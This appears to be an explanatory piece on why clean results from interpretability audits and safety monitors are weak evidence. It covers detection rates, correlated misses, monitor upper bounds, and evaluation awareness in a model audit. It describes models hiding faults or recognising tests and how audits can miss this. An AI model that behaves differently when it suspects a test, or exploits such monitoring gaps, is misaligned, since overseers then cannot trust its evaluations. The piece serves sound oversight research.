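A negative result from an interpretability tool is much harder to use than a positive one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and audits it with a tool that wrongly reports a fault in 10% of sound models. If the audit finds nothing, the developer's new estimate should depend on how often the audit finds a fault that exists.

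| Share of faulty models the audit detects | Chance of a fault after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 10% |

In the last row, the audit reports faults equally often in faulty and sound models, so a clean result doesn't change the probability that the model is faulty. A developer can't tell which row applies without knowing the detection rate.

Repeating the audit may not help, because the tool may miss the same faults every time. If a tool detects each fault half the time at random, ten clean audits are strong evidence that the model has no faults. But if it always detects half of all faults and never detects the rest, ten clean audits are no stronger evidence than one. The average detection rate is the same in both cases, so developers should report results for each kind of fault.

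The same problem affects a monitor that raises no alarms in use. If it has checked *n* conversations and its sensitivity is *s*, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful conversations is about 3/(*n* × *s*). After a million conversations without an alarm, the limit is about 3 per million if the sensitivity is 90%, and 300 per million if it is 1%. If the sensitivity is unknown, the limit can't be calculated.

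It also applies to readings of evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness* reports that white-box methods found signs of it in about 29% of Mythos Preview's audit conversations, and treats behaviour in the other 71% as more reliable. If these methods flag 60% of the conversations in which the model recognises a test and wrongly flag 5% of the others, the true rate would be about 44%, and the model would have recognised the test in about a quarter of the unflagged conversations.

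In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, the researchers found no features for deception or secrecy among those that changed during training. Anthropic warns that these experiments are "far from airtight". The researchers looked for features that differed between an early version and the final one, so they could have missed any that were equally active in both or that the SAE had never learned.

Developers can measure a tool's detection rate on planted faults, but a small set gives an imprecise estimate. If a tool found all 14 faults in a set, it could still miss up to 19% of similar faults (the 95% upper limit). The miss rate could be much higher for faults unlike any in the set.
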